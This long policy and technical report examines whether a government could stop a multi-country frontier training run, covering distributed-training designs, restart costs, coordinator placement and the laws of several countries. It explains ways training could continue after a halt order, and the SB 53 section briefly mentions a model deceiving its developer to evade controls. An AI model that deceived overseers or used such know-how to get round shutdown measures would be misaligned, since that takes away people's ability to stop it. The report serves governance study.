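Google published a version with such a rule in April 2026. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026) calls each participant a learner and describes a central program, the syncer, that merges the learners' results. In the example, each group of 10,000 chips could be one learner, for a total of ten learners.

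Learners train continuously. After every step, a learner sends the syncer a short report of how many steps and tokens it has completed. When updated weights arrive from the syncer, the learner copies them over its own. The syncer handles the model in fragments so that the links carry a steady flow of data instead of one large burst. In the experiments, the model was split into 24 fragments, and the syncer merged a different one at each step.

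To merge a fragment, the syncer waits for reports from at least $K$ of the $M$ learners. $K$ is the quorum, the smallest number of participants it needs before it updates the model. It then fetches the fragment from the learners that reported and computes a weighted average of their changes:

$$\Delta_p = \frac{\sum_m w_m \left( \Theta_p - \theta_{m,p} \right)}{\sum_m w_m}, \qquad w_m = c_m \times \frac{c_m}{s_m}$$

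$\Theta_p$ is the syncer's previous version of fragment $p$, and $\theta_{m,p}$ is learner $m$'s version. The weighting $w_m$ depends on how many tokens ($c_m$) and steps ($s_m$) the learner has completed since its last update, so a learner that has processed more text counts for more. An absent learner gets a weighting of zero and drops out of both sums. For most of the model, the team averages the size and direction of the changes separately, but an absent learner drops out there too. If the ten learners in the example work at the same speed, each counts for 10 percent, which rises to 12.5 percent for the other eight when the two in C are absent.

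With $K = 1$, the syncer can proceed as soon as any one learner reports, whichever country it is in, so A and B don't pause when C's learners stop. A higher quorum makes it more likely that an order from one country will stop the merging. An order from C would leave eight learners, an order from B seven, and an order from A five. If $K$ were 8, the run could keep merging without C but not without A or B. If $K$ were 10, any of the three countries could stop the merging, at least until the developer lowered $K$.

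The developer has good reason to choose a low quorum. Decoupled DiLoCo reports a test in which eight learners, using two generations of chips and running at different speeds, trained a model with 2 billion weights. When the syncer waited for all eight, the faster learners sat idle part of the time. With $K = 1$ the idle time disappeared, but the model was worse because the syncer often merged the results of a single learner. Adding a grace window, a short extra wait that fits into time the syncer has to spare, made the model about as good as with a quorum of eight and still left no chips idle. The paper's other experiments used $K = 1$ with a grace window as the standard setting.

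Evidence of how well the design copes with failures comes from both real tests and simulations. Douillard reports that training continued when entire learners failed, and that they rejoined when they came back. In simulations with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, at least one of eight learners was training practically all the time. The models in these experiments had at most 9 billion weights, and the model in Google's test across four US regions had 12 billion. Nobody has published a test with a trillion weights, or one in which half the learners are permanently lost.

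Such a model would also need a faster link than the 2 to 5 gigabits per second in that test. With 24 fragments and a 20-second step, each learner would send 83 gigabytes per step, which takes about 33 gigabits per second. Synchronous training would need 800 gigabits per second, even if each transfer could last the whole step. At 5 gigabits per second, a learner would have to spread each full exchange over at least 160 steps, or the developer would have to compress the data.

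### Where the coordinator sits

In the cases so far, the halting country has switched off only its own training chips. Country A also hosts the coordinator, so it can do more. How much more depends on how heavily the other sites rely on the coordinator.

In Google's system for Gemini 2.5, a single program directs all the chips in the run. If A shut that program down, the chips in B and C would still have power but would get no instructions, and elasticity would not help. Meta's copies of the model run more independently, but at the start of each step they report to a shared service that tracks which of them are healthy. Without it, they could not coordinate the next step. In either case, an order that reached only the coordinator would stop the whole run.

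A halt order could especially easily miss the syncer in Decoupled DiLoCo. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, because merging weights takes far less computing than training. It also holds the official version of the model, which includes the merged weights and the extra numbers that the outer optimizer needs. For a model with a trillion weights, this data would take up several terabytes and fit in the memory of a handful of large servers. An inspector looking for training chips or heavy power use could easily miss those servers. An order from A that covered "AI chips" might leave the syncer running, and B and C could use it to continue training.

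If the order did reach the syncer, the merging would stop immediately, but it is less clear what the learners would do. The team describes them as never waiting for the syncer, which suggests that the five learners in B and C would keep training separately. They would also have no signal to finish, because they get the run's overall progress from the syncer. But in the experiment with a quorum of eight, learners sat idle when the merging fell behind, so the software seems to limit how far they can run ahead. At most, the order would leave five increasingly different models, each training on 10,000 chips, instead of one model training on all the chips.

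An order that stops one learner has a much smaller effect. The run loses a tenth of its computing power, and the syncer continues with the other learners.

The syncer can be spread across several places, however. Google divides it into as many parts as there are learners, and these parts combine their results with one another. When a learner's chips fail, its part of the syncer keeps running and enters a zero for that learner. Google's bandwidth estimates assume that the parts combine their results between data centers, so some parts may well be in the same data centers as their learners. If C cut the power to the whole building, and not just to the training chips, it would also take down two parts of the syncer. The published design allows for missing learners but appears to assume that all parts of the syncer keep running. Merging might therefore stop everywhere until the developer replaced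 the lost parts. To avoid this, the developer could keep every part in A, but then an order from A could stop all of them.

### From an automatic stop to a lasting one

The table shows what would happen in the example if nobody stepped in. It assumes that each order shuts down all the training chips in one country, that the coordinator is entirely in A, and that A's order covers it too.

| Design | Order from A | Order from B | Order from C |
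|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous data parallelism | All sites stop within about 20 seconds | Same | Same |
| Elastic data parallelism | All sites stop within about a step and can't regroup | Pause of up to a few minutes, then A and C continue with 70,000 chips | Pause of up to a few minutes, then A and B continue with 80,000 chips |
| Pipeline parallelism | All sites stop within about a step | Same | Same |
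| DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | B and C finish the round (up to 2.8 hours), then stop | A and C finish the round, then stop | A and B finish the round, then stop |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, $K = 1$ | Merging stops at once; B and C may train separately for a while | No pause; A and C continue with 70,000 chips | No pause; A and B continue with 80,000 chips |

An order from B or C automatically stops the run in three of the five designs. But the developer's staff and coordinator are in A, where no order applies, so if it has a recent checkpoint there, it can reconfigure the run and start again. Even a full day's delay would be short compared with the 40 days of training that remained. The delay might be even shorter, because a government would probably announce an order before cutting the power. With a few hours' notice, the developer could save a checkpoint, remove C from the run between two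 steps and continue with the other sites.

An order from A is harder to get around, whichever design the developer uses. To continue the run, someone in B or C would need a usable copy of the model, a new coordinator, and staff who were able and willing to do the work. The coordinator is probably the easiest to replace, since it needs little hardware and the developer could keep a spare abroad. Staff may be the biggest obstacle, because the developer's headquarters are in A and an order there could forbid staff to help.

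A frontier run today would most likely be synchronous, with or without elasticity. OpenAI says it trains new models synchronously, and Google and Meta have built elastic systems for synchronous runs. According to Li and colleagues, when planning runs over longer distances, Meta considers only methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, because other methods would make the models harder to tune and debug. That rules out DiLoCo and its successors for now. So in a run like the one in the example, C could probably interrupt training for minutes or hours, but the stop would last only if the developer decided not to restart.

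## Could the run continue on the remaining sites, and at what cost?

The run could usually continue on the remaining sites, because developers restart large runs many times a day. Lee and colleagues report that Meta's runs for its Muse Wonder models averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 28 minutes, and the example run would have stopped about 3,000 times by day 60. Meta has since raised the average to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, or 32 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Despite the interruptions, goodput was above 85 percent in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It was above 90 percent in reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards the model for good answers.

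After an ordinary failure, the developer still has nearly all its machines. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, according to figures cited in *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026). In a study with 256 GPUs, it resolved 73 percent. When a machine needs repair, a spare can take over. A halt order puts a whole country's machines out of reach, so the developer has to restart with whatever it has in the other two countries.

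### What a restart needs

Kim and colleagues distinguish the model state, meaning the weights and optimizer state, from the process state, such as network connections and memory buffers. A restarted program needs both, but the software can rebuild the process state on any suitable machine. In their test on 64 GPUs, recovery with existing methods took 88 seconds, 53 of which were spent repeating lost work. Rebuilding connections on 100,000 GPUs still takes only minutes. The model state is harder to replace because it took 60 days of training to produce.

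If each site has a full copy of the model, the chips in B and C still hold the model state when A halts. But in an ordinary synchronous run, every program restarts from the last saved checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues report that at Meta, only one copy of the model writes checkpoints to permanent storage, since all the copies are identical. If that storage is in A, the developer may lose access to it along with A's chips. Faster systems keep checkpoints in the memory of other machines or on local disks, which would also become unavailable when the site halts.

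Extra copies help only if they are far enough apart. *PHOENIX* keeps spare copies of the optimizer state in the memory of other machines, and gives an upper limit on the chance of losing some part of it in any one step:

$$P_{\text{loss}} \le D \cdot p^{k+1}$$

Here $D$ is the number of parts, $k$ the number of spare copies of each part, and $p$ the chance that a copy fails during the step. With 128 parts and one spare copy of each, the paper's figures give a chance of about 1 in 78,000 over 100,000 steps. But this calculation multiplies the chances of separate failures, so it assumes that the copies fail independently. An order from A would shut down every machine in A at once, so a spare copy in B would help but one in another building in A would not.

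Keeping a copy of the checkpoint in another country is technically easy. The full-precision weights and the optimizer state need 12 bytes per weight, so the checkpoint in the example is 12 terabytes. Sending it takes 16 minutes at 100 gigabits per second and a little over 5 hours at 5 gigabits per second. A developer without a recent copy abroad has probably chosen not to keep one, perhaps because it fears theft.

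The remaining sites also need the training text. With batches of 60 million tokens, the size DeepSeek used, the example run reads about 26 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 100 terabytes, which each site could easily store (images and video would need much more). But if each site had only its own share, C would have a fifth of the text for the last 40 days, or 8 percent of the total, and the developer would have to fetch it from elsewhere or train without it. Meta's system has a related weakness. It trains on every batch exactly once, so a failed copy of the model later resumes where it stopped. If the copy never returned, its remaining text would go unused until someone reassigned it.

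Finally, someone has to restart the run. They need the training code, the passwords for the machines and any keys that decrypt the checkpoint. They also need to know the system well enough to set it up for a different number of chips. Finding such a person is mainly a problem if the order comes from A, where the developer's staff are.

### How much later the run would end

At the end of day 60, the example run still needs 4 million chip-days. Suppose the developer restarts within minutes, trains on the same text as planned, finds no replacement chips and loses no efficiency. The remaining time in days is then 4 million divided by the number of chips left.

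| Order from | Chips left | Time for the remaining work | Run ends on | Share of planned computing done by day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80,000 | 50 days | Day 110 | 92% |
| B | 70,000 | 57 days | Day 117 | 88% |
| A | 50,000 | 80 days | Day 140 | 80% |

The last column applies to a developer that finishes on the original date and accepts a less thoroughly trained model. A developer that instead completes the full training uses the planned 10 million chip-days and mainly loses time, because the remaining chips are busy for 10 to 40 extra days and can't train the next model or serve users.

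A more general formula allows for a slow restart and an old checkpoint:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{fL + s}{1-f} + r$$

$L$ is the number of days that were left, $f$ the share of chips lost, $s$ the days of work lost since the last usable checkpoint, and $r$ the number of days the run is stopped. For an order from C, with a checkpoint 33 minutes old and a 10-minute restart, $s$ and $r$ together add less than an hour to the 10 days.

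An early order delays the run much more than a late one. If A halted on day 10, the run would end on day 190 instead of day 100. If A halted on day 95, it would end on day 105. A government that wanted a long delay would therefore have to act early, when the partly trained model gives less cause for concern.

The delay also grows if A's order cuts off the latest checkpoints and the coordinator as well as the chips. Suppose the newest checkpoint outside A is a week old, and people in B and C need two weeks to set up a new coordinator. Repeating the lost week of work takes another two weeks on half the chips, so the run ends four weeks later, on day 168. If training also achieved only 85 percent goodput, as Meta's did, all the computing would take about 18 percent longer, with or without a halt.

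#### A smaller batch

With fewer chips, the developer can keep the batch size constant or let it shrink. *ElasWave* (2025) describes a system that keeps the batch size constant by dividing each batch among the remaining machines. In the example, a step would then take 25 seconds without site C, 29 without site B and 40 without site A. The learning process would stay the same, apart from rounding differences.

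If each chip instead processes as much text per step as before, steps still take 20 seconds but the batch shrinks. Without A, the batch would fall from 60 million tokens to 30 million, and the 173,000 remaining steps would become 346,000. Training on the same text would take 80 days either way if exchanges between sites took no time. If each exchange delayed the chips by a second, the extra steps would add two days.

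A smaller batch gives a noisier gradient, but that probably wouldn't hurt the model much here. Li and colleagues put the critical batch size of recent large models at tens of millions of tokens, and a batch of 30 million tokens is still in that range. The developer would probably also lower the learning rate. Salpekar and colleagues got the best results by multiplying it by the square root of the share of copies still running, which would be 0.71 without A and 0.89 without C.

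#### A lost optimizer state

The developer might have the weights but not the optimizer state, for instance if the only copy abroad was meant for testing the model. Adam would then have to rebuild its averages, which at common settings cover roughly the last 10 gradients and the last 20 to 1,000 squared gradients. This would take at most about half a day in the example. To avoid damaging the model in the meantime, the developer would start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually.

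When Douillard and colleagues switched partly trained models to DiLoCo, raising the learning rate again made the models' predictions worse for a while, but they recovered and ended up better as a result. Those models had at most 400 million weights. At a trillion weights, recovery might take longer or need several attempts, but the developer would probably lose days of work rather than the whole run.

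#### A lost coordinator

In a synchronous run, B and C can continue from a checkpoint once they have a new coordinator. Under Decoupled DiLoCo, a developer that lost the syncer and every checkpoint could average the slightly different models held by the learners in B and C, or choose one, and then start a new syncer. This would lose some of the momentum built up over earlier merges, which would probably be a minor setback, though no one has published a test of this recovery method.

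According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a learner that joins or rejoins the run copies the weights and optimizer state from another learner, but only after it receives a message from the syncer. The syncer also starts every checkpoint. If A shut down the syncer, B and C could no longer add learners or save a consistent checkpoint of the whole run until someone replaced it.

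*Agora* (2026) describes a way to train over the internet with no central orchestrator on the training path. That would remove one weak point, but the developer would still need people who could manage the run.

### Experiments with lost and added chips

Decoupled DiLoCo tested how well training copes with constant hardware failures. The team trained a model with 5 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens, using thousands of real chips while simulating the failures of a much larger system. Failures came at random, and with 1.2 million simulated chips, one failed every 26 seconds on average. Each failure removed the chip's whole group from training for a random length of time. The team shrank the real batch in proportion to the lost simulated capacity, so the failures affected the model's training.

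At 1.2 million simulated chips, goodput was 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners and 58 percent for elastic data parallelism. At 150,000 chips, the size closest to the example run, it was 98 and 88 percent. The models performed about equally well. At 1.2 million chips, the Decoupled DiLoCo model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on vision benchmarks, while the elastic model averaged 69.7 and 59.4. With no failures, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 69.8 and 58.8.

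That experiment lost an average of 12 percent of its computing time, a smaller share than the fifth of the chips that C hosts. A harsher test, with only two learners and 2.4 million simulated chips, more closely resembled losing A. Goodput, the share of computing time spent on useful work, fell to 54 percent. Compared with training without failures, a model with 2 billion weights averaged 54.4 instead of 55.1 on text and did slightly better on vision. The model was small and trained on only 26 billion tokens, but the result suggests that losing nearly half the computing time need not ruin a model.

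The team also tested adding learners to a run in progress. A model with 2 billion weights trained on four learners, and up to 12 more joined at intervals to imitate chips that are idle at night. Every run used the same total computing, half of it while the extra learners were available.

| Extra capacity while available | Training time, Decoupled DiLoCo | Training time, elastic data parallelism |
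|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 300% | 0.62 | 0.80 |

With four times the learners, the second half of the work should take a quarter of its usual time, bringing the whole run to 0.625 of its usual time. Decoupled DiLoCo's figures match this calculation at every level, so adding learners caused almost no delay. The benchmark scores barely changed. Elastic data parallelism saved less time because it had to pause whenever chips joined and its exchanges took longer between distant sites.

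A developer that lost A could therefore add replacement chips without starting again. If it found 50,000 chips by day 70, the run would end on day 105. With 20,000, it would end on day 120. Decoupled DiLoCo allows a new learner 24 steps to catch up, which is eight minutes in the example. Copying 12 terabytes in that time would require a link of 200 gigabits per second. An elastic synchronous run would have to stop for the transfer, but an eight-minute stop would hardly matter if the developer added chips only once. Finding tens of thousands of available chips would be much harder than connecting them. The most likely source is the developer's own data centers, if it is willing to serve fewer users for a few months.

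### From random failures to a halt

These simulated failures were random and brief and affected small groups of chips, whereas a halt order from A would permanently remove half the chips at once, possibly along with storage, the coordinator and the staff. The goodput figures don't measure how long people would need to recover from that.

In one respect, though, a permanent loss is easier to handle than a temporary one. Learners that return after a failure have outdated weights and optimizer states, which can disturb the other learners. If they never return, the main effect on the model is a smaller batch.

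Three other experiments come closer to a halt, each in a different way:

- Salpekar and colleagues tested long absences at Meta. On 256 GPUs, they trained models with 3 billion active weights and removed up to three copies of the model for 4,000 steps at a time, twice in every 11,000 steps. In the example, 4,000 steps would take 22 hours. The loss fluctuated more when three copies were missing, but the final models were about as good as those trained without failures on the same number of tokens.
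- Douillard and colleagues tested a permanent loss. One run used eight participants for the first half of training and four for the second. The model was about as good as one trained with four participants first and eight later. The total amount of computing determined the final quality, whatever the order. If this holds at a trillion weights, a run that lost A and continued to day 140 would produce about the same model as planned.
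- Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, tested the loss of whole sites in different countries. They trained one model with 0.6 billion weights on supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 kilometres apart. The Finnish and American sites trained together and then dropped out, and the Dutch site continued alone.

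The three-country test used a form of DiLoCo that treats any number of active sites as normal, including one or none. Each site had a full copy of the training text, and a coordinator assigned it small blocks for a limited time. If a site stopped responding, its assignment expired and the block went to another site. Over almost 24 hours with four departures, the coordinator took back 1.2 percent of the blocks it had assigned, and no block was lost or used twice. If the text had instead been split into fixed shares, a site's crash would have removed its whole share from the run.

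The resulting model was clearly worse than one trained at a single site. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, was 34.7 instead of 28.2. The departures probably weren't the main reason, since a run with just the Dutch and Finnish sites did even worse, at 37.5. Training at a single site was also much faster than training at two. Palanciyan and colleagues call the benefit "operational rather than competitive". The test shows that a run can continue after losing whole countries, but its model was more than 1,600 times smaller than the example's. The coordinator was also on a single virtual machine that kept running throughout, and nobody ordered the staff to stop.

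A better experiment could start with the simulator from Decoupled DiLoCo, which already produces scripted failures. Researchers could permanently remove 20, 30 or 50 percent of the learners 60 percent of the way through training, then compare the final model with one trained on the same text without interruption. This would test how well the training method tolerates the loss. To test how well the organisation copes, a developer could train a model with tens of billions of weights at three sites, then cut off one of them without warning, including its storage and network. In the hardest version, that site would host the coordinator and its staff would have to stay silent. The time until the other sites resumed training would give a realistic value for $r$.

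### When a local halt ends the run

A halt order most clearly stops the run when it leaves no usable copy of the model outside A. This could happen if the developer split the model's layers across the sites and kept all its checkpoints in A. B and C would then have only half the layers between them. Starting again from the first step on 50,000 chips would take 200 days and end on day 260. By then, most developers would probably prefer to train a newer design.

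A country that hosts most of the run's chips could also effectively end the run by shutting them off. If it had 90 percent of the chips and halted them on day 60, the other sites would need 400 days to finish the remaining work. The run could technically continue, but the model would probably be outdated long before it was finished. Losing 20 percent of the chips would delay the run by only 10 days, so a country like C can't end the run just by switching off its chips.

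A lack of qualified staff can stop the run even when B and C have plenty of chips and a recent checkpoint. The companies that run the data centers there can keep the machines powered and cooled, but they may not have the code or the keys, or know how to fix a run that becomes unstable. If everyone with that access and knowledge is in A and obeys the order, the run stops for as long as the order lasts. A developer with a second engineering team in B is much better placed to continue, provided that the team may lawfully do so.

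The developer may also decide that continuing isn't worthwhile. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the finished model. After a halt on day 60, the developer could do this early on the remaining chips and finish within days or weeks. The order would have ended the run, but the developer would still have a working model trained with at least 60 percent of the planned computing.

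## Which laws could order a training run to stop, and what do they attach to?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, the United States, China or Britain appears to give an official a clear power to stop a frontier training run because the model is dangerous. AI laws mostly regulate what developers publish, report and sell. The powers that could interrupt training come mainly from older laws on personal data, emergencies, communications and electricity.

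Many AI laws pick out frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token. The example model has 1 trillion weights and trains on about 26 trillion tokens, so

$$C \approx 6 \times 10^{12} \times 2.6 \times 10^{13} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{26}$$

This assumes that the model uses all its weights on every token. On day 60, the run has used about 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

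### The European Union

The EU's AI Act grants the most detailed powers over general-purpose models, but they apply only once a model is on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act covers foreign developers that sell in the EU, wherever they train. The 30,000 chips in country B would not by themselves bring the run under the Act, even if country B were an EU member.

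Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to make these requests and to fine a developer that ignores one up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 does not list an order to stop training. If a developer kept training a model that it already sold in the EU, the Commission could perhaps argue that reducing the risk required a pause, but no court has ruled on that reading.

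Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the Act, a model's life begins with its main pre-training run, and developers of the riskiest models should assess and reduce risks from then on. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the example run would pass in its first week. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold. Because developers plan their computing in advance, they may have to give notice before training starts.

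These early duties are hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). The most natural reading is that they bind a developer that intends to sell the model in the EU. On that reading, the Commission in the example could know about the run well before day 60 and warn the developer that it might keep the model off the European market. That would be a serious threat to a company with many European customers, but the company could still finish the model and use it elsewhere.

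The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further, because developers that sign its safety chapter promise to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. The developer makes that judgement first, so the promise works more like a company policy than a halt order.

Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a national authority to ban a company, temporarily or permanently, from processing personal data, including during training. In August 2024, after Ireland's regulator went to court, X agreed to stop using certain public posts by European users to train its Grok model. A month earlier, Brazil's data protection authority had used Brazilian law to order Meta to stop training AI on personal data from its platforms. It lifted the ban after Meta agreed to changes.

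Both cases show that a regulator can interfere with training before a model is finished. But they concerned the use of particular data, and a developer can often remove that data and continue training. A ban would be more disruptive on day 60, when the model has already learned from the text, but an authority would still have to base it on a breach of privacy rules, and a model trained on lawfully obtained data could be just as dangerous.

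### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or has started a run intended to exceed that. The example developer would therefore be covered from the first step, although its run would not pass 10²⁶ until day 65. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

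These duties can produce useful information during a run. For instance, a developer must report that a model deceived it to evade controls if this happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. But SB 53 gives California no power to stop the run after it receives the report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The ban applied only to deployment, so a developer could still have finished training a model that it was not allowed to release.

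Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could find that a developer's controls had failed, but the audit requirement does not itself authorize anyone to halt a training run.

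All three state laws place their duties on developers. None appears to require data center operators to be able to shut down a customer's training run. California's legislature approved such a requirement in 2024.

### The two shutdown duties in SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, is a useful drafting example because it would have put separate shutdown duties on developers and on operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

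The developer's duty applied to "covered models", which in the bill's first years meant mainly those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before starting to train one, the developer had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping:

- the training of the covered model;
- the covered model itself, if the developer controlled it;
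- all derivatives of the model that the developer controlled, such as copies and modified versions.

The developer also had to write down the conditions under which it would do this.

When a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster had to check who the customer was and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. A computing cluster meant machines linked by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

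Neither duty gave an official the power to order a shutdown directly. The attorney general could sue over violations and ask a court for an injunction, but the company normally decided whether to stop a run.

Suppose country A had enacted both duties before the example run began. The developer's duty would cover the whole run, because the definition counts all the computing and does not limit "training" to chips in A. In a synchronous run, the developer could comply with a single command from the coordinator. Under Decoupled DiLoCo, it would also need a way to stop each group of chips, since some groups might continue without the syncer.

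If a partner company in B took a checkpoint and continued training without the original developer's involvement, it might count as a new developer. A's law could require the original developer to stop, but it would not bind the partner unless A had authority over it.

The operator's duty would cover at most the 50,000 chips in A, and the split between countries might exempt even those. Over 100 days, A would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ training operations, B 5 × 10²⁵ and C 3 × 10²⁵, so no site would reach 10²⁶ alone. A strict regulator could argue that the test is whether the resources *could* train a covered model, given enough time, but the bill set no period for the calculation.

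The definition of a cluster raises a similar problem. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, so all 100,000 chips together would roughly meet the threshold of 10²⁰, while A's half would fall well short. Newer chips or lower precision would raise the figures. It is also unclear whether undersea cables between the sites would count as data center networking. If the developer owned the site, as Google and Meta often do, there might be no customer, in which case the operator's duty would add nothing.

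For A, which hosts the developer, the first duty is stronger. C may have little authority over a foreign developer, but it can send an inspector to the data center, so if it copied SB 1047, it would need the operator's duty. The threshold should change so that this duty applies to any site that takes part in a run above 10²⁶ operations in total, however small that site's share. The operator would then have to ask its customer about the rest of the run, since it can't measure computing done abroad.

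### What older American statutes might support

Without a specific law, a US president seeking to stop a training run would probably look to emergency powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has the most promising wording. After declaring a national emergency over a threat largely from abroad, the president can "prevent or prohibit" the use of property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest.

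In January 2024, the Commerce Department relied partly on this act when it proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models. An earlier executive order under the same act had allowed the department to restrict foreign customers' cloud accounts. This supports using the act against a foreign developer that rents chips in the United States. Using it against an American developer training on its own chips would be harder, because the government would have to identify both a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. The foreign interest would be easier to establish in a multi-country run, since foreign companies might own some of the sites or equipment.

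In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the act's power to "regulate" imports did not allow the president to impose tariffs. A halt order would fit the act's wording better, because the act explicitly mentions prohibiting the use of property. But a court might still doubt that Congress meant a law on foreign economic threats to cover domestic AI research.

The Defense Production Act offers a different route by allowing the president to prioritise defence contracts and "allocate" materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. The Biden administration used the act's information-gathering powers in its 2023 order on AI, which required companies to share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026). President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

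In February 2026, the Trump administration read the act more broadly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic remove limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by treating the company as a security risk and its model as essential to security. A government that tried to use the act to halt a model would face a similar difficulty, because the act exists to secure supplies for defence.

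One argument that a power to allocate can include a power to stop comes from 1942, when the US War Production Board used a similar wartime power to close most gold mines so that miners and equipment could move to metals needed for the war. The Supreme Court decided in 1958 that the government owed the mine owners no compensation. By analogy, a president might order a data center to drop a training run and use its chips for defence work. But the mines closed because the country needed their workers and equipment elsewhere, so a halt order meant only to prevent a dangerous model from existing would have a weaker basis. Either order would apply only to facilities in the United States, and the chips abroad would keep running.

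The president could also order the connections between sites cut. Section 706 of the Communications Act allows the president to close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. If the United States were country A, cutting the cables to B and C would stop a synchronous run within about one step, even with all the chips still powered. Sites using a low-communication method could keep training separately. Such an order would be drastic because the same cables carry other traffic. A dangerous model also might not create the state or threat of war that the law requires.

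Texas's SB 6 (2025), an electricity law, is the nearest thing to a legal off-switch for a site. It requires new grid customers of 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets utilities disconnect them during a severe power shortage. At the ratio Epoch AI used, 50,000 GPUs need about 136 megawatts and 20,000 need 55, so the law would cover a site like A's but not one like C's. The law shows that a state can require a remote switch at a data center, though officials may use this one only to protect the grid.

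Congress could remove much of this uncertainty. The AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill, would create a direct power over developers, but its sponsors' description leaves unclear whether it would cover a model in training.

### China and Britain

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They include requirements for training data, but exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. If a provider breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem, officials can order it to suspend the service, but a developer that hadn't yet released its model would have no service to suspend.

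China's research ethics rules could apply earlier. Under trial measures that took effect in December 2023, an ethics committee must review ethically sensitive research and can suspend or end a project it has approved. Developing algorithms that can mobilise public opinion also needs an additional expert review, and a large language model might well count as such an algorithm. The committee's power attaches to the research project, so it could in principle cover work on chips abroad if a Chinese organisation ran the project. But the committee usually belongs to the organisation that wants to do the research, and its members may hesitate to stop a run that has already cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

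China's Cybersecurity Law also allows the government to restrict network communications in a particular region during a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Like the American power over cables, this power could cut a Chinese site off from the rest of a run. Officials might not need a formal order, because a Chinese developer would be unlikely to ignore a private instruction to stop.

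Britain has no AI law that gives anyone the power to suspend training. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and can't give them orders. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers give directions to data center operators when a threat to their systems endangers national security. That wording fits a cyberattack much better than a dangerous model being trained in a data center. Alex Sobel's shutdown amendment would have filled this gap, but the government opposes a kill switch.

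The strongest existing British power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency has happened or is about to happen. Those regulations can prohibit specified activities, which could include training a particular model. The government would have to show that the situation threatened serious damage, for example to human life, and that existing laws might not be enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30 days unless the government makes new ones. In the example, a 30-day stop at a British site C would delay the run by only six days if the other sites continued, because C provides a fifth of the chips.

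### Voluntary stops and the proposal for a binding one

US federal policy currently leaves decisions about training to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies set up controls to monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees the results.

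The accord is unusual because it explicitly covers training, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and no one announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

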